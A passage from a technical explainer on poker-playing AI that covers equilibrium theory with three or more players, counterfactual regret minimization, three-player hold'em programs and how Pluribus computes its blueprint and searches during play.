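*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that learns its bet sizes instead of having them set in advance. At each decision, a neural network gives probabilities for folding, calling and several bell curves over possible bets. If the program picks a curve, it draws its bet at random from that curve. Training adjusts each curve's center, width and probability of being chosen. The program needs several curves because good play may mix small bets with very large ones, and a single curve centered between them would mostly produce medium bets.

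Strategies learned by self-play can cycle without settling, as each player keeps adjusting to the other. To prevent this, the researchers penalized moving too far from a reference strategy, which they updated periodically. In smaller games, the method matched or beat the final strategies of an established alternative with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples.

The program for heads-up no-limit hold'em started with curves centered on bets between a third of the pot and three times the pot, and trained for four days on a single graphics processor. It did not group hands or search during play. Because its training included many different bet sizes, it did not need to translate unfamiliar bets into familiar ones. It finished 13.5 mbb/game ahead of Slumbot over 900,000 deals, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two programs were about equally strong. That is a good result for so little computation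 and poker knowledge, but it is well short of the best heads-up play. GTO Wizard AI had beaten an earlier version of Slumbot by more than ten times as much.

Both this method and Spears's analysis cover only two-player games. Spears mentions side pots and collusion among the complications a third player would bring. With several opponents, the same bet may put one player all-in and cost another only a small part of a large stack, while a third has yet to act. Each may therefore have a different reason to call or fold.

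## Why equilibrium play loses its guarantee with three or more players

In heads-up poker with alternating seats, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. With a third player, an equilibrium is far harder to find, and a player who follows one can still lose. Even so, programs built with an algorithm designed for two players have won three-player hold'em competitions.

### Equilibria become hard to compute

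Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can find one in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for two-player games whose payoffs do not add up to zero, and Brown and Sandholm explain why three-player zero-sum games must be at least as hard.

Suppose two players each win 1 chip if they choose the same side of a coin, and nothing otherwise. This game is not zero-sum, but it becomes zero-sum if a third player pays out 2 chips whenever the first two match. The third player makes no decisions, so the equilibria stay the same. Adding such a player can make any two-player game zero-sum, so a fast method for finding equilibria in all three-player zero-sum games would also find them in all two-player games.

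Ganzfried and Sandholm describe the three-player problem as PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that certainly have a solution, though finding it may take extremely long. A computer can quickly restate each of them as a search for the end of a route through a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. A driver who starts at a junction with no street leading in must reach an end somewhere, but may have to pass an astronomical number of junctions first. Nobody has found a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem. These are the hardest problems in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

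The difficulty appears even in three-player Kuhn poker, which uses only four cards. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) presents an exact method and tests it on a version of the game without dominated actions. Ganzfried (2026) reports in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that the method did not finish within 24 hours on the full game. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), an improved version solved the full game in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the game with a fifth card in eight hours. Three-player limit hold'em is far larger, with about $5 \times 10^{17}$ information sets.

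### Different equilibria do not fit together

A player who could compute an equilibrium would still have to hope that the others had computed the same one. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from one another. Three players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, for example at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, but also at 1, 5 and 9 o'clock or any other rotation.

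Suppose each player works out an equilibrium separately. The first takes 12 o'clock from the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8. The second takes 5 o'clock from 1, 5 and 9, and the third takes 10 o'clock from 2, 6 and 10. The third player is two hours from the nearest rival instead of four and would do better at half past eight, so the three choices are not an equilibrium even though each player took theirs from one.

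In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can choose strategies from different equilibria and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. This is because all of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantee the same minimum average result against any opponent.

### An equilibrium strategy can lose money

*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) describes a game in which three players each stake 1 chip and secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, they take their chips back. Otherwise, the two who match split the third player's chip. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, because either choice breaks even on average against two random opponents.

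Now suppose two of the players always choose heads. The random player breaks even when the coin comes up heads and loses a chip when it comes up tails, for an average loss of half a chip. If only one player had switched to heads, no one's average would have changed. An equilibrium only ensures that no one gains by deviating alone, and here two players have deviated.

In three-player Kuhn poker, a player can lose more even while everyone stays in equilibrium. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) worked out a family of equilibria by hand in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*. In all of them, Player 1 checks every card at the start. Player 2's strategy ranges from never making the first bet to always betting the ace, the highest card, and bluffing a quarter of the time with each of the two lowest cards, the queen and the jack.

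The first two rows of the table show the results at these extremes, in thousandths of a chip per deal.

| Player 2's strategy | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets first | −20.8 | −20.8 | +41.7 |
| Bluffs as often as possible | −31.3 | −20.8 | +52.1 |
| Comes from a different equilibrium than Player 3's | −20.8 | −31.3 | +52.1 |

By bluffing, Player 2 transfers up to 1/96 of a chip per deal from Player 1 to Player 3 at no personal cost. Player 1's losses grow by half, and no change of strategy by Player 1 alone would reduce them. Earlier researchers had deliberately constructed a poker example with this property, but nobody designed this game to have it.

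The last row shows what can happen when players follow different equilibria. In some equilibria, Player 3 bluffs with the jack half the time, so Player 2 can afford to call an occasional bet with the queen. In others, Player 3 bluffs only with the queen, so when Player 2 holds the queen, a bet from Player 3 always means the ace. In the case shown, Player 2 still calls that bet one time in eight. The situation comes up in two of the 24 possible deals, and each call loses one extra chip, which accounts for Player 2's loss of 1/96 of a chip.

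Szafron and colleagues therefore recommend the strategies from the family in which Player 3 never bluffs with the jack and Player 2 bluffs equally often with the jack and the queen. These strategies have the best worst-case result, but only if the other players also choose from the family.

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each of the $n$ players in a symmetric game should aim instead for at least $1/n$ of the total payoff. In poker with rotating seats and no fee, that means breaking even. The paper identifies conditions under which a player can achieve this and gives algorithms for doing so. The coin game shows that some conditions are necessary. Whatever mixture of heads and tails a player settles on, two opponents who always choose the less frequent side will win at least half a chip per round. Brown and Sandholm set aside such theoretical goals for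 six-player poker and aimed to beat strong human players consistently.

### How CFR works

Most strong hold'em programs compute their strategies with some form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). On each iteration, or round of self-play, the program compares what every action at an information set would have earned with what its current strategy earned. The difference is the action's regret, and the program keeps a running total $R(a)$ for each action $a$. It then sets the probability of each action by a rule called regret matching:

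$$\sigma(a) = \frac{R^+(a)}{\sum_b R^+(b)}$$

Here $R^+(a)$ is the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If no action has a positive total, the program can use any probabilities, such as equal ones.

Before adding a regret to the total, the program multiplies it by the probability that the cards and the other players' actions would lead to this decision, assuming the player does everything possible to reach it. This "counterfactual" assumption lets the program keep learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

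In this example from two-player Kuhn poker, the second player has the queen and faces a bet. On the first iteration, both players act at random, so the bettor is equally likely to have the jack or the king. On the second, the bettor always bets with the king and never with the jack, a strategy invented to keep the numbers simple. The second player has a 1/6 chance of facing this decision on either iteration.

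| Iteration | Chance of calling | Folding earns | Calling earns | Total regret for folding | Total regret for calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1 | 0 | −1/12 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 100% | −1 | −2 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 50% | | | | |

On the first iteration, the current strategy loses half a chip on average. Calling would have done half a chip better, which, weighted by 1/6, adds 1/12 to the total for calling and subtracts 1/12 from the total for folding. Only calling now has a positive total, so the program always calls on the second iteration. That loses 2 chips where folding would have lost 1, which adds 1/6 to the total for folding. The two totals are now equal, so the program goes back to calling half the time.

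The current strategy can keep swinging, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average of all the strategies used so far approaches an equilibrium. Gibson (2013) sets out the theory in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. A player's average regret over $T$ iterations shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\epsilon$, neither could gain more than $2\epsilon$ by abandoning the average strategy.

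### What remains with a third player

Regrets still shrink with three players, but the average strategies may not approach an equilibrium. A player's regret measures how much better another strategy would have done against the opponents' actual history of play. With one opponent, that history is equivalent to the opponent's average strategy, but two opponents' strategies can be correlated in ways that their separate averages don't preserve.

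Suppose two opponents in the coin game both choose heads on odd iterations and tails on even ones. Each has chosen heads half the time, so each one's average strategy is to toss a coin. Their choices always matched during those iterations, but would match only half the time if each tossed a coin separately. A strategy that did well against their past play may therefore do badly against their average strategies.

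The history itself approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator would pick one iteration at random and tell all the players to use their strategies from it, and no player could gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always use one fixed strategy. But a poker table has no mediator, and the condition is weak. Gibson gives an example in which the mediator tells a player a quarter of the time to choose a strictly dominated option, which is one that always does worse than some alternative.

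The average strategy can also be dominated, even when the players have no regret. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and the first wins 3 chips if they match and nothing otherwise. The first player can instead take a safe 2 chips. If both alternate between left and right in step, the first player earns 3 every time and has no regret. But the first player's average strategy, choosing left or right at random, earns 1.5 chips on average whatever the other player does, which is less than the safe 2.

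Gibson proved a more useful result about the current strategies, which concerns iteratively strictly dominated actions. An action is iteratively strictly dominated if it is strictly worse than an alternative once the players have ruled out other such mistakes. In two-player Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the jack is strictly dominated, and so is folding the king. An opponent who avoids both mistakes folds the jack and calls with the king, so betting with the queen no longer gains anything over checking and is dominated too.

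With any number of players, the share of CFR iterations in which the current strategy uses such actions falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the opponents keep reaching the information set often enough, and that it becomes rare for an information set to have no action with positive total regret. Gibson could not prove that the second condition always holds, but found that such cases did become rare in simplified three-player hold'em.

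Avoiding iteratively dominated actions can be enough to play well in a small game. Gibson ran a tournament of two-player Kuhn poker that included a program which avoided these actions and otherwise acted at random. It broke even against three equilibrium strategies but won more overall, 43 thousandths of a chip per deal compared with their 33 to 36, because it won more from the weakest program. Three-player hold'em is too complex for anyone to identify dominated actions beyond obvious errors such as folding the best possible hand. It is still unknown how much of CFR's success in that game comes from avoiding dominated actions.

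### Three-player hold'em programs

Abou Risk and Szafron first tried CFR on small three-player games. In Kuhn poker it came very close to an equilibrium, and no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips per deal by deviating. In a three-player version of Leduc hold'em, they found possible gains of 0.11 to 0.13 chips and concluded that CFR had failed to find an equilibrium. This was the main evidence from poker that CFR can miss an equilibrium with three players. MacQueen and Wright repeated the Leduc experiment 30 times with different starting points in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), and in every run the possible gain fell to 0.017 chips or less within 10,000 iterations.

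Memory was the main obstacle in limit hold'em. A strategy that only distinguished above-average from below-average hands in each betting round took more than 32 gigabytes. Abou Risk and Szafron's best program sorted hands into 16 groups per round but did not store a hand's groups from earlier rounds. It won the three-player events of the 2009 computer poker competition, averaging 319 mbb/game against pairs of programs from other universities. A variant that switched to specially computed two-player strategies after certain early folds came second with 299 mbb/game.

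The same program did very badly against some weak opponents. In an earlier test, the researchers seated it with two programs that ignored their cards, one that always raised and one that called or raised at random. The future champion lost 636 mbb/game, more than the 500 it would have lost by folding every hand. A cruder CFR program, with only two groups of hands per round, won 734 mbb/game against the same pair. The champion had probably learned little in training about opponents who constantly raise with weak hands, but its coarse grouping of hands may also have contributed.

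Gibson's program won the 2012 events. It distinguished hands much more finely in the 0.023% of betting sequences that came up often or involved large pots. Against the winners from 2009, 2010 and 2011, it gained 24 mbb/game, compared with 11 for the 2011 winner. Gibson then repeated the computation but kept only the current strategy, because there is no theoretical reason to prefer the average with three players. This version surpassed 25 mbb/game after five days, while the average strategy needed 20 days and twice the memory. Pluribus also used a variant of CFR in its six-player self-play.

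### Solving a three-player tournament

In some restricted games, researchers can compute a strategy and then check how close it is to equilibrium, even if the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find one. Ganzfried and Sandholm did this for the last three players in a no-limit tournament with 13,500 total chips and blinds of 300 and 600. Players could only go all-in or fold before the flop, and stacks came in multiples of 300, which left 946 possible combinations of three stacks.

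A tournament pays prizes by finishing position, so a player's expected prize is not proportional to their chips. Suppose the prizes are \$50, \$30 and \$20, and the stacks are 5,000, 4,900 and 100. The largest stack goes all-in, and the player with 4,900 has an even chance of winning if they call. Calling and folding are about equally good in chips, but folding is worth more money. Folding is worth about \$40, because the player with 100 chips will soon be out. Calling leads to either first or third place and is worth \$35. A call also raises the expected prize of the player with 100 chips, who takes no part in the hand.

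The researchers needed a value for every combination of stacks. They started from the Independent Chip Model (ICM), a formula popular with poker players, which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. For second place, it removes each possible winner's chips in turn and applies the same rule to the remaining players. For each combination, the program then used fictitious play, in which every player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponents' average play so far. This gave new values for all the combinations, and the program repeated the whole process 21 times.

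Fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge with three players, but it did here. The researchers later calculated that no player could gain more than \$0.0488 of the \$100 prize pool by deviating. This bound applies only when players either go all-in or fold. The researchers conjectured that the strategies would stay close to equilibrium if players could also make smaller bets, but they could not prove it, partly because two players might collude.

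When all stacks are equal, the solution has the big blind call two all-in opponents with 2.1% of hands in the tournament, compared with 19.7% in a single deal for money. ICM was off by \$0.37 on average and by as much as \$2.99. The error was largest when the big blind had only 900 chips, because the formula ignores the cost of the blinds.

### Does poker nearly split into two-player games?

MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for CFR's success with more than two players. In some games, each player in effect plays a separate two-player game against every other player, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. If the payoffs in each two-player game always add up to a constant, such as zero, the coordination problem disappears. Average strategies from low-regret self-play then approach an equilibrium.

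This alone does not make the strategies safe. In one of their examples, two players attack each other while a third relaxes. If only one attacker turns on the third player, that attacker gains nothing, because they lose as much to the other attacker. But if both turn on the third player, the third player loses to both of them. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that equilibrium play in the whole game must also be close to equilibrium in each two-player part.

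Suppose a game's payoffs differ from those of such a split game by at most $\delta$, and no player could gain more than $\gamma$ by deviating in any two-player part. With $n$ players, new opponents can then reduce a player's average result by at most

$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

Poker does not split exactly into separate two-player games. Suppose a player with the worst hand wins 1 chip if both opponents fold and loses 1 chip if either or both call. The first call costs the player 2 chips, and a second call costs nothing more. If the payoffs came from two separate games, the second call would cost another 2. MacQueen and Wright analyze a small game of this kind and show that it does split once players stop taking the dominated action of folding good cards. A game may therefore be close to splitting in the situations that sensible players reach, even if it is not close everywhere.

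They tested this on three-player Leduc hold'em, using strategies from 900 runs of a faster version of CFR. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which limits the loss to about 0.026 chips per deal. The largest losses they observed were about 40% of the limits they calculated. In a small cooperative game based on Hanabi, where self-taught partners can learn incompatible signals, $\delta$ was 0.5 and players could lose almost the whole payoff.

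The Leduc limit covers only opponents who learned by the same method. It would not have protected the 2009 champion from opponents who raised without looking at their cards. Hold'em is too large to test in this way, so the explanation is a conjecture for that game. It is more plausible because a fold before the flop left only two players in 52% to 70% of deals when Abou Risk and Szafron had their programs and an older one play three-player limit hold'em against copies of themselves.

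### Solvers for up to nine players

Commercial solvers now compute preflop strategies for full tables. Pitt (2026) reports in *More Powerful Than Ever* that GTO Wizard released a tournament version in September 2026 that handles up to nine players with stacks of up to 250 big blinds. It solves most situations in about a second, whereas users previously waited around 30 minutes after changing a stack size.

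These solvers approximate an equilibrium of a smaller game. They allow at most three players to reach the flop, so they leave out deals in which a fourth player calls. Users choose which raise sizes to allow, and in tournament mode the solver values chips with ICM. Even an exact solution of this smaller game would not protect a user whose opponents play differently. Users can partly allow for this by fixing an opponent's strategy at one decision and having the solver recompute the rest, but they must know how that opponent plays.

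## How Pluribus plays against five opponents

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, although nobody can compute an equilibrium for that game. Before a match, Pluribus plays against copies of itself to produce a blueprint, which is a rough strategy for the whole game. During a match, it follows the blueprint for most of the first betting round and searches for a better strategy in later rounds. It does not adapt to its opponents' habits.

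Suppose Pluribus is Player 6 in the six-player hand described earlier. It holds the king and jack of clubs, and Player 4 has just raised to $300.

### The strategy computed in advance

Pluribus computed its blueprint with a sampled form of CFR. Ordinary CFR works through every possible deal and action on each iteration, which would take far too long here. The sampled version picks one seat as the learner and deals one set of cards. It tries every action available to the learner, but only one action each time another player has to act.

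Suppose the learner has the king and jack of clubs, faces the raise to $300, and currently folds, calls and raises equally often. In this sample, folding earns nothing, calling gains $300 and raising loses $150, for an average of $50. The program therefore adds −50 to the total regret for folding, 250 for calling and −200 for raising. It can work out what each alternative would have earned because it controls all six seats. A single sample depends heavily on luck, but the luck averages out over many iterations.

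The copies start by playing at random, so the first regrets come from games against very bad opponents. To reduce their influence, the program multiplied all its totals every ten minutes during the first 400 minutes by

$$\frac{T/10}{T/10+1}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the start. The factor is 1/2 after ten minutes, 2/3 after twenty and 3/4 after thirty. Regrets from the first ten minutes end up with about a fortieth of the weight of those from the last ten. Brown and Sandholm suspect that this made learning about three times faster, based on tests in parts of the two-player game.

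After 200 minutes, the program also began skipping actions with total regret below −300 million. It still tried them in 5% of iterations, in case they had become worthwhile as the other copies improved. It never skipped actions in the last betting round or actions that immediately ended the hand, because skipping those would have gained little.

The blueprint treats all 169 types of starting hand separately. In each later round, it sorts every combination of private and community cards into one of 200 groups and plays all the hands in a group the same way. A group contains 6,434 combinations on average on the flop and about 12 million on the river. Skipping bad actions makes this grouping less harmful because good players fold most hands before the flop. The program spends less time on situations it would never reach and fits each group's strategy to the hands it would still hold.

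The blueprint allows between one and 14 raise sizes, with the most choice in the first round. Brown and Sandholm picked the sizes by hand after seeing which ones earlier versions of Pluribus used. On the turn and river, the first raise can be only half the pot, the whole pot or all-in, and later raises can be only the whole pot or all-in. These rules allow 664,845,654 sequences of actions, but self-play reached only 413,507,309 of them, or 62%. The program saved memory by reserving space for a sequence only when it first came up.

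The computation took eight days on a server with 64 processor cores and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost at about \$144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus, their two-player program, had needed millions of core hours for its precomputed strategy.

Some of what Pluribus learned agreed with conventional advice. It experimented with opening a pot by just calling the big blind, then gradually stopped doing so except from the small blind. But it often started a round by betting after ending the previous round with a call, which many players consider a mistake.

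### The first betting round

Suppose the blueprint includes a raise to $300 and gives a 50% probability of calling it with the king and jack of clubs. Pluribus picks an action at random using the blueprint's probabilities, and in this case it calls. Player 1 folds and Player 2 calls.

In this round, Pluribus searches only if an opponent's raise differs by more than $100 from every raise size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain in the hand. Otherwise, it uses the pseudo-harmonic mapping.

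### Estimating the hidden cards

For each player, Pluribus keeps a table of probabilities for the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Every pair starts at 1/1,326, and the program updates the tables with Bayes' rule at the end of each betting round.

Suppose that in Player 2's position the blueprint would call with a quarter of all hands, including every pair of fives, and would raise with every pair of aces. After Player 2 calls, the probability that Player 2 has a pair of fives rises from 0.45% to 1.8%, and the probability of aces falls to zero.

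Pluribus is not given Player 2's actual strategy, so it assumes that Player 2 would act as Pluribus would in the same position. It takes the probability of each action from the blueprint until it has run a search, and from its most recent search after that. A human might sometimes just call with aces to set a trap, and in this example Pluribus would then rule out aces for the rest of the hand.

Like Loki, Pluribus also keeps a table for itself, because its opponents' best replies depend on all the hands it might hold.

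Players 1, 3 and 5 have folded. Brown and Sandholm define the starting point of a search as a probability distribution over complete situations, including every player's private cards. They do not specify whether the program keeps a folded player's table, or whether it uses that table to adjust the probabilities of the remaining cards. If it drops the table, it ignores the bunching effect.

### Where a search starts and stops

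The flop is the king of spades, the eight of hearts and the three of spades. Pluribus now searches for a new strategy, starting from the beginning of the betting round. How far ahead it looks depends on the round and the number of players.

| Round | When Pluribus searches | Where the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | After an unusual raise, with at most four players left | At the end of the round |
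| Flop, at least three players at the start | Always | At the start of the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first |
| Flop, two players at the start | Always | At the end of the hand |
| Turn and river | Always | At the end of the hand |

Three players have reached the flop in this hand, so the search stops early. A bet counts as a raise for this purpose, so if Player 4 bets and someone raises, the search goes no further along that line.

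The search runs CFR on a small game with one to six raise sizes and between 100 and 2,000 sequences of actions. On this flop, it treats each of the 1,176 possible pairs of private cards separately, but it sorts hands in later rounds into 500 groups per round. Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold, then acts on the result for its actual hand, the king and jack of clubs. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two processors and uses less than 128 gigabytes of memory.

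Player 2 checks and Player 4 bets $500 into the pot of $950. If the search did not include a bet of this size, Pluribus adds it and searches again from the start of the flop. The new search can then recalculate which hands Player 4 would bet. A search that started after the bet would have to use the earlier estimate of those hands.

Pluribus calls. If Player 2 then made an unfamiliar raise, instead of folding as in the original hand, Pluribus would search again from the start of the flop but keep its call with the king and jack of clubs fixed. Otherwise, the new solution might always raise with this hand at that point, so its plan for play after a call could be nonsense. The search can still change the opponents' strategies and what Pluribus would have done with other cards.

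### Why positions at the edge have no fixed value

A chess program can look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is. In poker, the value of a position depends partly on how the players reached it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

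Suppose one player chooses in secret before the other. The first player searches one move ahead and assumes that the second will play the equilibrium strategy. Rock then earns

$$0.4(0) + 0.4(-1) + 0.2(2) = 0$$

and paper and scissors also earn zero. All three choices look equally good, so the search might settle on always playing rock. A real opponent could then switch to paper and win every time.

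The solution is to let the opponent choose a strategy at the edge of the search. Suppose the options are always rock, always paper and always scissors, and the first player chooses them with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. The opponent's average gains are

$$\text{rock: } 2s-p \qquad \text{paper: } r-2s \qquad \text{scissors: } 2p-2r$$

At least one of these is positive unless the first player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. The search can now find the equilibrium even though it still looks only one move ahead.

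### Four ways to continue the hand

Poker has too many strategies to list, so Pluribus gives each player four. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that favor folding, calling or raising. To make each version, the program multiplies the blueprint's probability of the favored action by five, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table shows the result for an invented decision where the blueprint calls half the time.

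| Strategy | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Biased towards folding | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Biased towards calling | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| Biased towards raising | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |

When the search reaches its edge, each player still in the hand chooses one of their four strategies, or picks among them at random, at the same time as the others. The choice may depend on the player's own cards and the betting, but not on anything hidden from that player. With three players left, there are 64 combinations of strategies.

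A one-sided plan for the flop does badly against these choices. If Pluribus planned to bluff too often, for example, its opponents could switch to the strategy that calls more on the turn and river. CFR treats the choice of strategy like any other action and adjusts it along with the others during the search.

In the earlier two-player version of this method, only the opponent could choose how to continue, while the searching player had to follow the blueprint. This gave the opponent too much power and made the searching player too cautious. In Pluribus, the searching player can choose too, which Brown and Sandholm found simpler and more effective.

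The best evidence that the choice helps comes from Modicum, a heads-up program that Brown and colleagues built to run on a four-core processor. They tested it with no search, with a search that assumed everyone would follow the blueprint past the point where the search stopped, and with a search that let the opponent choose among several strategies from that point. They played it against Slumbot and against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition.

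| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) | Against Slumbot (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one strategy at the edge | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Offering several strategies clearly helped against Baby Tartanian8. The gain against Slumbot could be luck, because the margins of error overlap.

In a smaller form of heads-up hold'em that ends after the flop, Brown and colleagues measured how much a perfect opponent would win from the search. They tested its response to a bet of three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the original strategy. With one strategy at the point where the search stopped, searching did worse than rounding the bet to a size the original strategy included. With 16, it did almost as well as if the bet had been included from the start. No such test exists for six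 players, so it is unclear how much Pluribus loses by using only four strategies.

### The turn and the river

In the original hand, Player 2 folds and the turn card is the two of diamonds. Pluribus updates its tables using the strategies from its last search and starts a new search that runs to the end of the hand. Both players check. The river card is the eight of clubs, and Player 4 bets $1,200 into the pot of $1,950. Pluribus adds this bet to the options in its search if it isn't already there, searches again and calls.

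Pluribus loses to Player 4's ace-king, but the call could still be correct, because the search compares the average results of calling and folding against all the hands Player 4 might have.

CFR's average strategy still includes some poor actions from early iterations, so Pluribus plays the strategy from the last iteration of its search. It uses the average only to update its tables. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that playing the last iteration's strategy could in principle make the program easier to exploit, but they consider its play too unpredictable for anyone to do so in practice.

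### Why earlier search methods would not scale

Libratus avoided having to value positions by always searching to the end of the hand, usually from the turn onwards. Such a search grows exponentially with the number of players, because each one adds possible bets, calls and folds as well as hidden cards. Brown and Sandholm judged that useful searches on the flop with more than three players would probably be infeasible without a depth limit.

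DeepStack stopped its searches early and used a neural network to estimate the value of each hand from the pot, the community cards and both players' ranges. This avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem, because the network gives different values when a player's range changes. But training the network required solving many poker situations, which took over a million core hours, compared with about 700 for Modicum's whole strategy.

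The network also has to recalculate its values whenever the search changes a player's strategy, and sampled CFR may do that millions of times in one search. For two players, the network takes in more than 2,000 numbers. Full ranges for six players would contain 7,956, and the training would have to cover many more combinations of ranges. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, DeepStack's approach is also limited because it has to consider every situation consistent with the public information, and some games have too many.

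Brown and Sandholm estimate that limiting search depth cut the computing power and memory Pluribus needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Facebook (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, said earlier techniques could not have handled six-player poker even with 10,000 times as much computing power. Neither figure comes from an experiment. Brown and Sandholm did not measure what each improvement contributed because that would have taken too many hands and too much money.

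### What has no proof behind it

CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with more than two players, so the blueprint may not be close to one. The method of choosing strategies at the edge is proven only for two-player zero-sum games in which the players have enough strategies to choose from. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that it still works in practice with more players.

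Assuming that opponents act as Pluribus would is not guaranteed to work, even with two players. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows why with a coin game. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and then Player 1 does the same. Player 1 wins 1 point if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two thirds of the time.

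If Player 1 assumes that Player 2 has followed this strategy, heads and tails both earn 2/3 of a point on average, so a search could return heads every time. If Player 2 then switched to tails, Player 1 would win nothing, although choosing heads only two thirds of the time would still have earned 2/3 of a point on average.

Researchers call a search that relies on such an assumption "unsafe". A "safe" search lets the opponent either play on or take a fixed payment based on what the opponent could have earned against the blueprint. The searcher then has to find a strategy that makes playing on no more attractive than the payment. In two-player zero-sum games, solving this problem exactly gives a strategy that is no easier to exploit than the blueprint.

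Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe search because it usually wins more in practice and was about four times faster in six-player poker, since the program could ignore hands that a player would already have folded. Starting each search at the beginning of the round reduces the risk, because the opponents' strategies for the whole round can still change. Even if Pluribus's tables were exactly right, its solution would be optimal only if two players remained or all the remaining players used the same solution.

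Safe search loses its guarantee with a third player, because a change of strategy can move money from one opponent to another. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give an example in which the searcher's new strategy takes 1 point from one opponent and gives it to the other. The first opponent could avoid the loss by changing strategy, so the players are no longer in equilibrium. But that opponent still cannot earn more than before, so the problem can be detected only by checking the other opponent's gain.

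A search can increase the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Li and Huang proved a limit on that increase. In poker without a fee, the limit depends on how much the searcher could have improved on the blueprint, how much of that improvement the search missed, and how much the opponents could now gain by responding to the new strategy. A program can calculate the limit after each search and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high.

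They tested this on small poker games. They counted a search as harmful if it added more than 0.02 antes to the largest possible gain from deviating.

| Search method | Harmful in three-player Kuhn poker | Harmful in three-player Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 12% |
| Standard safe search | 29% | 2% |
| Safe search with Pluribus's weighting of hands | 20% | 2% |

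In Kuhn poker, the method with Pluribus's weighting was harmful in 43% of searches with four players, 11% with five and 36% with six, although each figure comes from at most 11 searches. The check rejected every harmful search. In the three-player games, the check accepted 43% of this method's searches in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc hold'em.

The tests used only Pluribus's way of weighting hands, so they do not show how often its own searches are harmful. A harmful search also does not necessarily lose money, and on average the searches earned more than the blueprint did against opponents who followed the blueprint. Li and Huang's proof covers only searches that run to the end of the game, so it does not apply to Pluribus's shorter searches on the flop. They call this the main open problem.

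### Search and learning since Pluribus

Pluribus has few direct successors. Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that the team would "close the books on poker" because it had reached the final milestone. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for the main parts of Pluribus but withheld the program because people play poker for money and could misuse it.

Kubicek and colleagues developed a search method that keeps training a neural network during play, so it does not need to list every situation in the part of the game it is searching. It won over 80% of games of Battleship, a guessing game, against an opponent that did not search. They tested it only in two-player games.

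Self-play learning has also worked in Liar's Poker, in which players make rising claims about the digits in everyone's hidden hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that reached the level of elite human players in games with several players. The paper also questions how much hold'em tests play against several opponents, because most players fold in the first betting round, often leaving only two, whereas everyone in Liar's Poker stays involved throughout.

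This objection applies to much of what Pluribus does after the flop. When only two players see the flop, Pluribus searches to the end of the hand, much as Libratus did. It needs the four continuation strategies after the flop only when at least three players see the flop. But before the flop, Pluribus has to account for up to five opponents in every hand, and it makes most of those decisions from the blueprint alone.

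## Measuring skill when luck dominates

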